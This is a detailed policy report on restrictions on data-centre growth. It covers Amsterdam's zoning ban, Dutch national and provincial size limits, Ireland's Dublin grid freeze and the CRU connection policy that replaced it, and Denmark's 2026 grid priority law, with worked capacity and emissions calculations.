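On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, announced an immediate moratorium on new data centres. They lifted it a year later, according to DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*. Amsterdam's draft rules of July 2020 allowed limited growth under strict conditions. According to the Dutch technology news site Computable (2020), Marieke van Doorninck, the city executive's member for planning, said that months of home working and video calls had shown how much people relied on good connections.

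The council adopted the rules in December 2020, and the municipality's current policy summarises them (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026). Data centres could add grid connections of up to 670 megavolt-amperes (MVA) by 2030. An MVA is a unit of connection capacity close to a megawatt, so the city treated the limit as 67 MW of growth a year. New sites had to be in one of four areas where data centres were already concentrated: the port, the Schinkelkwartier, the Amstel III business park and the Science Park. Operators also had to use energy and water efficiently and reuse their waste heat.

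By mid-2021 the city was studying how to tighten these rules, at the council's request, because the electricity grid was filling up. In November 2023 the council took a preparatory decision, which froze applications while the city wrote a new zoning plan. The first draft of the new policy capped growth at 350 MVA and allowed further projects only if they served a direct and demonstrable "Amsterdam interest". Companies complained that this requirement was unclear. The city dropped both the cap and the requirement, and chose a general ban with a few exceptions.

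The city's executive proposed the ban on April 15, 2025. Three days later, NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025) reported it as a decision, but the council had not yet adopted it. The council's resolution, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025), shows that it did so on June 12.

Accounts also differ on how long the ban will last. Reuters reported that it will last until at least 2030, while Computable reported 2035. The policy runs to 2030, but a Dutch zoning plan generally stays in force until the council changes it. The 2035 date may come from plans for the grid. The city said it could reconsider growth after a grid expansion planned for that year, in its reply to objections from three companies and a trade association (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters*,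 2025).

### What the ban covers

The city imposed the ban through an umbrella zoning plan, which adds one set of rules to the existing zoning throughout the municipality. It prohibits new data centres and expansions with more than 2,000 square metres of floor space and a grid connection above 5 MVA, about a tenth of New York's threshold. Because a project must exceed both limits, a small building packed with AI servers could fall outside the ban. The city says it will judge smaller projects case by case.

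For larger projects, the policy is "no, unless". The city can still grant a permit that departs from the zoning plan in the four areas named in 2020, but only if the developer had applied, or begun preliminary talks with the city, before December 28, 2023, the day the draft plan went on public display. The project must also suit its location and meet sustainability conditions and national and provincial rules. Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022, is a fifth permitted area and has no cut-off date.

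The plan affects only new applications, so developers who already hold a permit need no exception. Switch Datacenters, a Dutch operator, had asked to increase one site's power connection from 10 to 30 MVA, and its permit was final before the council voted. Another company, Global Switch, still needed a permit, but the city agreed to let it expand to 65,900 square metres, in line with a 2013 master plan, if it met the conditions.

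In January 2025 the city estimated that exempt projects could add another 350 MVA, or somewhat less if developers dropped some of them. Amsterdam's data centres had contracts for about 150 MW in 2024, according to Liander, the regional grid operator, so the exempt projects could more than triple that total. For the next decade, the ban affects which companies can grow more than it limits overall growth.

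### How the Dutch grid filled up

Electricity reaches Amsterdam over high-voltage lines run by TenneT, the national grid operator. Substations lower the voltage and feed Liander's network, which supplies homes and most businesses. Very large users can connect directly to TenneT's grid. Each line and transformer can carry a limited amount of power at once, so congestion depends on peak demand.

A large user's contract sets the most power it may draw, and the grid operator has to plan for that amount even if the user does not need it yet. Data centres reserve more than they use. In 2024 the recorded peaks of Amsterdam's data centres added up to about 100 MW, two thirds of their contracted capacity.

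Switch Datacenters used that gap to make one of the better objections to the city's draft. It asked the city to count only physical congestion, when the lines are full, and not contractual congestion, when they are full only on paper. If much of the problem is contractual, grid operators could connect some users by reclaiming unused capacity, without building anything. The city avoided the question by removing the word "congestion" from the zoning rules.

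When contracts and expected growth exceed what the network can carry, large users have to wait for new or bigger connections. TenneT said in October 2023 that the high-voltage grid in Noord-Holland, Amsterdam's province, was full. In principle, it can grant no new or larger connections to large users there until about 2032. TenneT's warnings also led to a six-month halt on new connections in Utrecht in 2026, according to *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (Darroch, 2026).

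The national regulator allows some projects, including safety services, housing, schools and health care, but not data centres, to move up the waiting list. Even these projects must wait until grid capacity is available. NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026) reports the city's warning that grid congestion threatens new homes, dozens of schools, asylum shelters and a planned library. Around Amstel III, the grid cannot supply the 5,500 to 8,000 homes the city wants to build.

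Expanding the grid takes land as well as time. A June 2024 study found that Amsterdam would need three fewer substations if it limited data centres, saving about 21,000 square metres, or roughly three football pitches. That is a small area for a whole city, but it excludes underground cable routes and the safety zones around them. A single 40 MVA data centre normally needs five cable circuits under the streets. Amsterdam has almost no unallocated land in the four data centre areas, and when land becomes available, the city wants to use it for housing, parks, sport and other businesses.

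Data centres used 4.6% of all Dutch electricity in 2024. Their consumption had tripled since 2017, according to The Firewall's *Datahonger van Big Tech leidt ook in Nederland tot meer datacenters* (2026). The local share is probably much higher, because the Amsterdam region contains about 71% of the country's data centre floor space. Liander's figures give a rough upper limit for the sites on its network in the city. If they all ran at their recorded peaks throughout the year, they would use

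100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh.

All Amsterdam's households together used about 869,000 MWh in 2024.

### Equinix's two projects

The US company Equinix plans four 60-metre towers on the Amstel III business park, in the south-east of the city. According to NL Times, this would be the company's tenth data centre in and around Amsterdam. The project lies in one of the permitted areas, and Equinix applied before the ban.

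NL Times lists an 80 MW grid connection and annual consumption of 779,000 MWh for the complete site. The two figures cannot cover the same demand, because an 80 MW connection running constantly would supply only about 701,000 MWh a year. Consuming 779,000 MWh a year would take an average of 89 MW, the figure The Firewall uses, so the 80 MW may cover only part of the site's demand.

NL Times reported in July 2026 that Equinix had its construction permit, but the official notice, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied's *Ontwerpbesluit ter inzage gelegd* (2026), describes only a draft decision to grant it. Objections were open until August 17, and by then the agency, which handles environmental permits in the region, had received more than 400 of them. Many residents objected to the use of drinking water for cooling, which could reach 1.1 billion litres a year. Dylan Bakker, who started the campaign,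 said people there would rather have homes than a data centre. According to Darroch, the municipality says it would face legal action and penalties if it revoked permission at this stage.

Equinix will build one tower first because TenneT cannot supply the whole site until it finishes large new substations around the city, probably in 2036. Until then, the tower will run on Liander capacity that Equinix applied for years ago. Equinix says it is taking only half of what Liander could offer and will give that up once TenneT connects it. Even so, the data centre can start years before some of the homes planned for the same business park. The priority rules determine who gets spare capacity but have little effect on capacity that a grid operator has already promised.

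In return, Equinix will supply free waste heat for homes and offices, and offer the municipality the ground floor and surrounding land for local facilities.

An Equinix site on Chocoladeweg in Weesp would presumably be the eleventh. The company already had a permit to depart from the old zoning there, so the ban does not apply. In September 2026 the city's executive said it wanted to take the site out of the ban's zoning plan, according to WeesperNieuws' *Datacenter Weesp aan Chocoladeweg mag ondanks Amsterdams verbod gewoon doorgaan* (2026). Equinix still cannot start building straight away. The executive's proposal would loosen the ban slightly and appears to be the main change to Amsterdam's policy in 2026.

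### The national rule on hyperscale data centres

In February 2022, the Dutch government froze new hyperscale data centres for nine months while it wrote planning rules. Until then, local authorities had decided whether to allow such centres. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch call a halt to new massive data centres* (2022) notes that Facebook's plan for a huge data centre in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, had caused a major controversy, although the freeze did not apply to it.

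The permanent rule took effect on January 1, 2024. It confines the largest data centres to the Eemshaven, a port in the northern province of Groningen, and Hollands Kroon, a rural municipality in the north of Noord-Holland where Microsoft has a large campus. Existing data centres and those that had permission before the rule took effect are exempt, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*.

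A provincial rule sits between the national rule and Amsterdam's ban. It was still a strategy without legal force when DLA Piper (2022) described it, but it has since become binding on municipalities.

| Level | Data centres covered | Where developers can build |
|---|---|---|
| National | More than 10 hectares of built area and at least 70 MW | Eemshaven and Hollands Kroon |
| Noord-Holland | More than 2,000 m² and at least 5 MVA | Business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon |
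| Amsterdam | More than 2,000 m² and more than 5 MVA | Nowhere, apart from the exceptions |

Each of the three rules has a size limit and a power limit, and applies only to projects that exceed both. This matters most at national level, where the size limit is 10 hectares, about 14 football pitches. A developer can stay below that limit by building upwards, however much electricity the data centre uses. Equinix is building a 150 MW data centre in Lelystad, more than twice the national power limit, on a 10.5-hectare site. According to Omroep Flevoland's *Advies*, the site must also hold offices, water tanks and a substation, so the data centre buildings may well cover less than 10 hectares. The national rule is therefore better suited to protecting open countryside than the grid.

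### Microsoft's three towers

The most disputed project under these rules is in Amsterdam's western port area, where the British developer Pure DC is building three 85-metre towers. Microsoft will be the only tenant, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. The permit application lists the towers' electricity consumption as 807,000 MWh a year, an average of 92 MW.

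DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026) reported in January that the project could go ahead. Pure DC had a separate permit for each tower, and the province told one of its councillors that the three data centres "do not meet the criteria for a hyperscale". Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water* calls this a loophole and says each permit was just below the threshold.

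The division into three explains less than these reports suggest. Pure DC applied for the permits in 2019 and received them in 2020, two years before the government introduced the national threshold, so it cannot have split the project to avoid it. The three towers also have a combined built area of only 2.2 hectares, so the 10-hectare limit would not have stopped them even as a single data centre. The case is therefore better evidence that the threshold misses tall buildings than that a company dodged it.

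Campaigners had a different complaint, summarised in parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. They called the towers a speculative development that had been running since 2019 while the city and the state restricted everyone else. Old permits and promises of grid capacity become more valuable when nobody else can get them, so developers who reserved early can benefit from restrictions whether or not they had a customer.

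The lower house has since passed a motion asking the government to tighten the legal criteria for hyperscale data centres. In October 2026 the government told parliament that it wanted stricter European rules on their energy and water use (Hartholt, 2026, *Kabinet wil strengere Europese regels voor datacenters*). Such rules could make new sites more efficient but would not by themselves close the gap in the Dutch size limits.

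### What the industry and the city say

The data centre industry's main argument is that Amsterdam's ban adds little, which is largely true until about 2032 because TenneT can connect hardly any new large users before then, whatever the zoning plan allows. When the city froze applications in 2023, the Dutch Data Center Association called the decision symbolic because grid congestion was already blocking growth (*DDA disapproves establishment decision by Municipality of Amsterdam*). The ban matters more for the grid built after 2032. Grid operators plan substations for expected demand, so ruling out new data centres now reduces what they have to build and leaves more of the new capacity for other users.

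The association also argued that data centres strengthen the grid by building their own substations. Equinix argued only that the restriction is unjustified for data centres that build their own. Stijn Grove, the association's director, went further in a June 2026 magazine from NVM (2026), the Dutch estate agents' association, and called data centres the solution to congestion, not its cause. The city replied that a private substation still draws power from TenneT's overloaded high-voltage lines. As long as those lines are the bottleneck, the city has the better argument.

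The industry's argument about waste heat is stronger. Hot water is expensive to move over long distances, so a data centre outside the city can heat fewer homes, and the homes it cannot reach may need electric heat pumps. The city answered that it had other options, such as the municipal heat network. But that network still needs a source of heat, and a source other than a data centre could also add to demand on the grid.

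The city's own policy contains another argument for large data centres. The Dutch government closed 64 computer centres around the country and moved their work to four data centres, which cut its electricity use from 235,000 to 128,000 MWh a year. If Amsterdam's ban prevents similar moves, organisations may keep running inefficient server rooms. But a new data centre saves electricity this way only if it replaces old equipment, and much of the demand from AI adds to existing demand.

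The trade association warned that companies would invest in other countries and that Amsterdam would lose its position as an international hub. It named Booking.com, Uber and Adyen among the companies with ties to the city's data centres. The city accepted that data centres matter to the economy but questioned whether providing for them was its job rather than the national government's. Zita Pels, then the city executive member responsible for sustainability, said that data centres took too much space and energy in a city with a housing shortage.

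The policy's defenders also care about who uses the computers. Alongside the ban, the council passed two motions, one calling for a data centre policy that takes account of geopolitics and the other asking data centres to give something back to the city. Equinix has stressed that Amsterdam companies will use its new towers, a claim Microsoft cannot easily make about a site it has leased in full.

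Companies also complained that they had planned investments based on the 670 MVA the city offered in 2020. The city replied that they should have known about the congestion, and that it was already taking into account every project anyone had brought forward. If so, the ban removed room for future growth but cancelled no project under way.

### Whether growth moved to nearby municipalities

In 2020 Amsterdam planned to put its next group of data centres in Almere, 30 km away, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*. But Amstelveen, the municipality just south of Amsterdam, declared that it would not cooperate with data centres on its land (Gemeente Amstelveen, 2021). Flevoland, the province that contains Almere, Lelystad and Zeewolde, imposed its own temporary moratorium.

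Developers are still building or planning data centres around the city. In summer 2026 EdgeConneX received permits for two data centres at Schiphol-Rijk, in Haarlemmermeer, according to two notices from Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, both titled *Vergunning verleend* (2026). In July, Switch Datacenters signed an agreement with the municipality of Uithoorn, Liander and dozens of greenhouse growers as a first step towards a data centre in an area that officially has a building stop, according to van der Beek's *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan* (2026).

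On December 2, the province granted an exemption for a data centre of about 10,000 square metres in Aalsmeer, outside the three municipalities its rules allow. Provincie Noord-Holland's *Provincie verleent ontheffing voor datacenter in Aalsmeer* (2026) says the developer must be able to supply waste heat and may not take water from nearby ditches. The municipality of Aalsmeer still has to decide on the building permit.

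Amsterdam's restrictions probably did not displace all of these projects. The Aalsmeer developer applied before that municipality adopted its own ban in mid-November 2023, so the project cannot be a response to Amsterdam's 2025 decision and is unlikely to be a response to the freeze a week before the Aalsmeer ban. EdgeConneX might have chosen Haarlemmermeer anyway, because the municipality already had a large group of data centres around Schiphol and the province had named it as a suitable location.

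The largest estimate of planned growth comes from Leitmotiv, a think tank that took part in protests against data centres in November. In *How many more data centers can one Dutch province handle?*, van Veen and von Witzleben (2026) count 26 planned projects in Noord-Holland with a combined demand of 1,900 MW, almost 13 times what Amsterdam's data centres had contracted in 2024. They used permits, satellite images and company announcements, and estimated a project's power from its floor space where they had no better source. The province had refused to give journalists its own list. The total covers the whole province, so it is of little use for estimating how much growth Amsterdam displaced. A full grid may also delay or stop many of the projects.

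National figures are also ambiguous. Dutch data centre floor space grew by 14% in 2020, the year Amsterdam lifted its moratorium, but by only 4% in 2023. Most of that slowdown came before the November 2023 freeze, so congestion, the earlier rules or weaker demand must explain it. Some growth may have gone abroad. Shortly before the moratorium's fifth anniversary, DatacenterDynamics reported that Paris was about to overtake Amsterdam as Europe's third-largest market.

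Moving a data centre to Aalsmeer, Uithoorn or Haarlemmermeer frees land in Amsterdam for housing, but all three municipalities are in Noord-Holland and depend on the same high-voltage grid, which is full.

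## Dublin's grid connection freeze and what replaced it

From November 2021 to December 2025, developers could get almost no new grid connections for data centres around Dublin. Ireland's energy regulator and its grid operator imposed the freeze by withholding electricity, as Texas later did with its pause; the city council had not banned data centres. The policy that replaced the freeze allows new connections, but a large data centre must provide enough generation or storage to match its maximum demand.

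### How the freeze began

EirGrid runs Ireland's high-voltage grid, and ESB Networks runs the local networks. They decide on individual connection applications under rules set by the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). The Irish Times' *Power-hungry data centres fuel increasingly fractious debate about squeezed national grid* (2026) dates the row over data centres to 2021, when a senior EirGrid executive drew attention to how much power they use.

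That year, EirGrid forecast that Ireland could run short of generating capacity over the next five winters, because old power stations were closing while demand from data centres grew. The power lines around Dublin were also filling up. A new power station in the west of Ireland would have helped with the shortage of generating capacity, but it would not have relieved the lines around Dublin.

In November 2021 the CRU told both operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider the data centre's location, whether it could provide its own generation and whether it could cut its demand on request. The CRU held that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the criteria were so strict that they produced one anyway, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data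 centre connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry.

The operators judged location by broad region, so a site beside a substation with spare capacity could fail because it was in greater Dublin. About 97% of Irish data centres are in Dublin, according to the law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), so a freeze there affected nearly the whole industry. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy* describes the 2021 direction as a reactive measure intended for the short term, but it lasted four years.

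### Growth during the freeze

Irish data centres used almost twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2021. The figures below are from the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Its *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) covers the years up to 2024, and the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026) reports the 2025 figures.

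| Year | Growth in data centres' consumption | Share of Irish metered electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015. In 2023 they overtook urban homes, which used 18% (Doherty, 2024, *Data centres used more than 20% of Ireland's electricity last year*). All Irish homes used 28% in 2025. The totals for data centres are partly estimates, because the Central Statistics Office has no separate category for them in its source data. It finds them by searching for known operators, reading industry reports and examining customers with high consumption, so it may miss small ones inside office buildings.

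Consumption kept rising because the freeze did not apply to existing contracts, so operators could fill buildings with servers for years without a new connection. EirGrid expects contracts already signed to raise data centres' consumption from 9.4 million MWh in 2025 to 14.6 million in 2034, or 31% of national demand. Its figure for 2025 is well above the 7.7 million MWh that the CSO measured, perhaps because the two define data centres differently. The forecast for 2034 is still plausible, because consumption would have to grow by only about 7% a year from the CSO's figure to reach it, which is slower than it grew in 2025.

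Some developers looked for sites far from the capital. A US company chose County Mayo, on the west coast, because of electricity constraints around Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

Other developers turned to gas. EirGrid does not control the gas network, so a developer without a grid connection could apply to Gas Networks Ireland and generate electricity on site. Microsoft, for example, planned a gas-fired plant of about 170 MW at its Grange Castle campus in west Dublin. A data centre that relies on gas and has no connection to the electricity grid is called "islanded". Government policy opposes islanded data centres that run mainly on fossil fuels, but the December 2025 decision did not add specific rules for gas connections.

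In 2026 the CRU also warned that large new users, mainly data centres and power stations, could soon have a major impact on the gas network. It proposed that new industrial customers with a peak demand above 50 MW of gas be required to accept interruptions until the network is stronger. That much gas can produce perhaps 20–25 MW of electricity. Under this rule, an islanded data centre would need another fuel, such as diesel, to keep running when its gas was cut off.

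The proposal exempts gas-fired generators that sell into the wholesale electricity market. Plants that large data centres build under the new connection policy must sell into that market, so the proposal would mostly affect developers who avoid the grid. The consultation closed on August 5, 2026.

### What a new data centre must provide

The CRU published its new policy on December 12, 2025. It covers only data centres, and applications made before that date remain under the 2021 rules. The requirements depend on a site's maximum import capacity, which is the most power it may draw from the grid. The table follows *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

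| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to below 10 MVA | On site, behind the data centre's own meter, matching its full capacity | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA and above | On site or nearby, with its own meter and grid connection, matching the data centre's full capacity | 80% of annual demand |

Developers of AI data centres will nearly always be in the top tier. Their power plants must be dispatchable, meaning they can produce power when the grid needs it, and must take part in the wholesale market. The data centre buys its electricity from the grid like any other customer and pays network charges, while the plant sells its output separately. The plant therefore adds to the country's supply and does not replace the data centre's backup generators.

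The rule requires a data centre's plant to be able to match the centre's maximum demand, but the plant may run for only part of the year if other power stations are cheaper. The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026) is slightly wrong to describe the rule as requiring data centres to supply as much electricity as they take out.

"Nearby" means close on the electricity network, with no limit in kilometres. Ideally, the plant connects at the same point on the grid as the data centre, but developers can propose alternatives. Several data centres may also share one plant if the grid operator agrees.

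The policy does not exclude Dublin. Grid operators must now assess the network at each proposed site rather than across a broad region. DC Byte's *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres* (2026), a market analysis, states that large projects must be in an unconstrained part of the grid. In its own summary, the CRU says only that grid operators must consider whether the location is constrained. They can still refuse a connection on that basis, so the freeze may well continue in practice in the parts of Dublin where the network has no spare capacity.

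The renewable electricity must come from additional projects in the Republic of Ireland. A developer can build a wind or solar farm or sign a long-term contract with someone who does, but cannot count a project that has had support from a state renewable energy scheme. Developers have six years from the day the data centre first draws power to meet the requirement, but they must present a credible plan when they apply. Massachusetts requires a full annual match but does not limit it to renewable sources.

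Data centres must report every year on their progress towards the 80% target. If one misses the target, or if its generating plant proves unreliable, the grid operator can reduce how much power it may draw. The operator can also make the connection "non-firm", which lets it cut the supply when the network is under strain. Data centres that provide the required generation are exempt from the separate emergency rules that let operators order large users to reduce demand.

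The operators must also regularly publish where the network has spare capacity and report to the CRU on how the policy is working. Developers complained during the consultation that they could not tell which sites had a chance of being connected. Better maps of capacity should stop some of them buying land where they will never get a connection.

### What a 60 MW project would have to build

A developer who wants to draw up to 60 MW (about 60 MVA) would be in the top tier. The plant must match those 60 MW after "de-rating", a reduction that allows for the chance that it will be unavailable when the system is short of power. The CRU's policy takes the de-rating factors from the country's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available. The factors change over time, so the ones used here are illustrative. If a gas plant counts for 90% of its size, the developer needs

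60 MW ÷ 0.90 ≈ 67 MW.

Batteries are also allowed, but they count for less because they run out. At 40%, the developer would need 150 MW of them.

The renewable requirement is based on annual consumption. A site that averages 70% of its maximum draws 42 MW, and 80% of that is 33.6 MW. Irish onshore wind farms produce perhaps 30% of their maximum output over a year, so the developer would need

33.6 MW ÷ 0.30 = 112 MW of wind turbines.

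The wind farm also counts towards the first requirement, but only for a small part of its capacity, because the wind may not be blowing when demand peaks. If 10% of its capacity counts, it contributes about 11 MW, and the gas plant can shrink from 67 MW to about 54 MW. In total, the developer would have to build or pay for about 166 MW of power plants to run a 60 MW data centre.

The gas plant has to be ready before the data centre can draw its full 60 MW, though the gas plant and the data centre can both grow in stages. The wind farm can come as much as six years later.

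### Applications and approvals in 2026

The operators had until March 31, 2026 to publish a process for applicants under the policy. In January the government released a Large Energy User Action Plan for placing very large users near renewable generation, including in "green energy parks", especially from 2030.

Neither the CRU nor the operators appear to have published a count of applications under the new rules, and no data centre is publicly known to have connected under them. The lack of connections is unsurprising after one year, since a developer has to plan a power plant as well as a data centre. Interest is high, with early responses to the operators' market survey pointing to another 5,800 MW of potential demand, nearly as much as Ireland's record peak demand. Like the queue in Texas, this figure probably includes many projects that nobody will build.

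The clearest decisions of 2026 concerned planning permission, which developers need in addition to a grid connection. The Mayo project lost its permission in September on climate grounds, while a larger one near Ennis, in County Clare, kept its permission. The Irish Times' *High Court green light for €1.6bn Ennis data centre* (2026) describes a plan for six data halls on 145 acres. Planners approved it in 2024, and in October the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026). Both projects are in the west and predate the new policy, so they are weak evidence of whether developers can build in Dublin again.

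Demand forecasts have risen. A parliamentary committee heard in September that data centres could account for about 35% of Irish electricity demand by 2035 (The Irish Times, *New data centres designed for AI*, 2026). A new AI data centre can need more power than 100,000 homes, according to the same article.

### The industry's objection to the cost

At an illustrative €1.5 million per megawatt, the 67 MW gas plant in the example would cost about €100 million. *Power Before Revenue* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), an investor newsletter, warns that developers who budget for a building now have to finance a power plant before they receive any rent.

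The CRU responds that the plant can earn money in the wholesale market, but it has also made that income harder to borrow against. New power plants in Ireland can normally win ten-year contracts in the capacity auctions, while plants built for data centres can bid only for one-year contracts, and lenders will value one year of guaranteed income much less than ten. The CRU set this limit in response to concerns that these plants could distort the auctions, and that the system would be short of power if developers failed to deliver them.

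*Re-balancing the digital bargain*, an analysis by the law firm Philip Lee, warns that the data centres' customers may have to cover the whole cost of the plants if the plants earn too little, and that the new requirements may make some marginal projects unviable. But under the old arrangement, other electricity customers would have paid for more of the extra capacity.

In The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026), an industry lobbyist says the wait for grid connections is deterring investment and argues that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problem. A policy change could speed up decisions, but it would not add power lines around Dublin.

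### Gas emissions and the court case

Three environmental groups, Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth, want the courts to overturn the policy. They argue that it breaches Ireland's climate law and the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) says the rules would lock the country into expensive, high-emission gas for years.

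This objection is strong largely because of the six-year delay. The 60 MW data centre in the example would use about 368,000 MWh a year. If gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh supplied all of it, emissions would be about 147,000 tonnes a year until new wind or solar farms opened. This is an upper estimate, because some of the grid's electricity is already renewable. But existing wind farms already supply other customers, so gas would probably meet most of the new demand.

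Emissions would continue even after the six years, because the 80% target, like Massachusetts's match, applies only to the annual total. Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a think tank, told The Irish Times (2026) that the target was a step change, but conceded that significant fossil fuel use was possible during the six years.

A new data centre increases electricity demand wherever the gas plant that supplies it is located, so on-site plants are only part of the problem. The required plant may seldom run, and its main effect on emissions could be indirect, since a developer who has paid for a gas plant has a reason to keep using it. Batteries would avoid this, but the de-rating rules make them a more expensive way to meet the requirement.

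The CRU replies that it has no power to cap data centres' emissions or make them offset those emissions. It argues that the climate law does not extend its functions, and that it based the 80% rule on a separate duty to take renewable energy policy into account. Its lawyers told the High Court in November that its primary role was to protect the security of electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

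Critics say the courts have already rejected this narrow reading. In the Coolglass case, about a wind farm that planners had refused, the High Court held that public bodies must act in line with the state's climate plans as far as practicable. Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin politician, argues in *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable* that the Supreme Court's later ruling in the case left the CRU without a defence. She says the regulator "could just say no" to data centres that are inconsistent with Ireland's climate obligations.

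Arthur Cox notes that EU law sets out specific grounds for refusing a grid connection, which limits the CRU's freedom to turn data centres away. But the CRU has already found a legal basis for requiring 80% renewable electricity, so it could presumably have asked for a higher share or a shorter deadline.

The High Court began hearing the case on November 17 (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026), and a judgment was still pending in early December. Zara West of the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) expects the challenge to add to the uncertainty for developers. If the groups win, the court could send the policy back to the CRU to rewrite, and the 2021 direction and its freeze might apply again in the meantime.

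## Denmark's grid priority bill and the EU's efficiency rules

Denmark's parliament passed the grid priority bill on October 1, 2026, and it took effect on October 12. Most new data centres now come last in line for grid connections, behind households, health care, industry, transport and renewable energy. On November 30, Energinet, the state-owned company that runs Denmark's high-voltage grid, announced that it had no capacity for any of these data centres.

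European Union (EU) rules on data centres apply in Denmark, as they do in Amsterdam and Dublin. They cover reporting and efficiency and do not limit how many data centres companies can build. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity.

### The four categories

The law, known in parliament as L 23, amends Denmark's acts on electricity supply and renewable energy. It lets Energinet and the local network companies choose between applicants, who fall into four categories. An applicant's category depends on how critical the project is to society and how much it helps the shift away from fossil fuels, according to the Danish newspaper report *Minister om akutplan* (B.T., 2026).

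The descriptions below draw on *Дания одобрила «чрезвычайный план» для электросетей* (2026) from ServerNews, a Russian trade publication. The amounts waiting come from Green's *Batteries and data centres shut out of Danish grid for now* (2026).

| Category | Projects | Waiting in November 2026 | Room on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Households, small businesses, and critical functions such as defence, health care and emergency services | 9,000 MW | Yes |
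| 2 | Electrification and green energy, including industry, heating, heavy transport and hydrogen | 13,000 MW of production, 8,000 MW of consumption | For most |
| 3 | Batteries and other storage | 23,000 MW together with category 4 | None |
| 4 | Large consumers that could strain the grid, including most data centres | See category 3 | None |

A data centre that serves a critical function belongs in category 1. During the summer, the governing Social Democrats said Denmark needed electricity for transport, industry and heating more than for "power-hungry foreign-owned datacentres", Computer Weekly reported. But the categories depend on what a data centre is for, so a Danish company's commercial data centre also goes to the back of the queue.

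Many data centres are hard to classify this way, because one building can both store hospital records and train AI models. The energy ministry can set the detailed priority rules itself, according to IENE's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026). A later minister could therefore probably change the boundary between categories 1 and 4 without a new law.

### Who gets connected when there is too little capacity

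Before the law, grid capacity went largely to whoever had applied first. Suppose a local grid has 100 MW to spare and five applicants want a total of 190 MW. The table lists them in the order they applied.

| Applicant | Request | Category | First come, first served | Danish priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 70 MW | 4 | 70 MW | 0 |
| Battery park | 30 MW | 3 | 30 MW | 0 |
| Factory replacing gas boilers | 50 MW | 2 | 0 | 50 MW |
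| District heating plant | 30 MW | 2 | 0 | 30 MW |
| Hospital | 10 MW | 1 | 0 | 10 MW |

Under first come, first served, the data centre and the battery park take all the capacity, and the hospital has to wait for a new line. The Danish categories instead give 90 MW to the last three applicants, and the remaining 10 MW is too little for either the battery park or the data centre, even though the data centre applied first. If another factory applies next year, it will presumably move ahead too, so the data centre may wait indefinitely unless the grid grows faster than demand in the higher categories.

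First come, first served means officials don't have to judge whose project matters more. But it also rewards companies for applying before they have land or money, as in Texas. Energinet had begun to deal with this before the law by favouring mature projects among large consumers from February 1, 2026, according to *First Come, First Served Is Abolished* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Moalem Weitemeyer.

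When the law passed eight months later, the energy ministry still described first come, first served as the current system. The two accounts probably refer to different decisions. In a customer leaflet, Energinet (2026) describes its maturity rules as setting the order in which it handles cases. The law, by contrast, determines who may have the capacity. Under the February rules, the data centre in the example could still have come ahead of the hospital if it had land, permits and financing.

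### How long the queue is

The queue came to almost 60,000 MW in November. In June, B.T.'s *Politisk flertal vil prioritere adgang til presset elnet* (2026) equated a queue of that size with eight times Denmark's current electricity consumption. That implies current demand of about

60,000 MW ÷ 8 = 7,500 MW,

which is closer to a winter peak than to an average day.

The comparison overstates future demand because the queue also includes wind farms, solar parks and other power producers. Without the 13,000 MW of production in category 2, the queue is about six times current demand, similar to the ratio in Texas. The Danish queue probably also contains speculative projects, though the maturity rules should have removed some of them.

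The 23,000 MW covers both data centres and batteries, and no separate figure is available for data centres. Another 2,000 MW of new data centres already have a connection or an agreement for one. That is more than a quarter of the 7,500 MW above, so data centres' electricity use could keep rising for years under the new law, as it did in Ireland during the Dublin freeze.

### The parties behind the law

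Energinet stopped connecting new projects in March 2026. It had drawn widespread criticism, including from Denmark's national audit office, for expanding the grid too slowly. Samira Nawa, the energy minister, presented an emergency plan on June 29 and warned that some applicants would be rejected immediately. The government introduced the bill on August 20, after a consultation in July.

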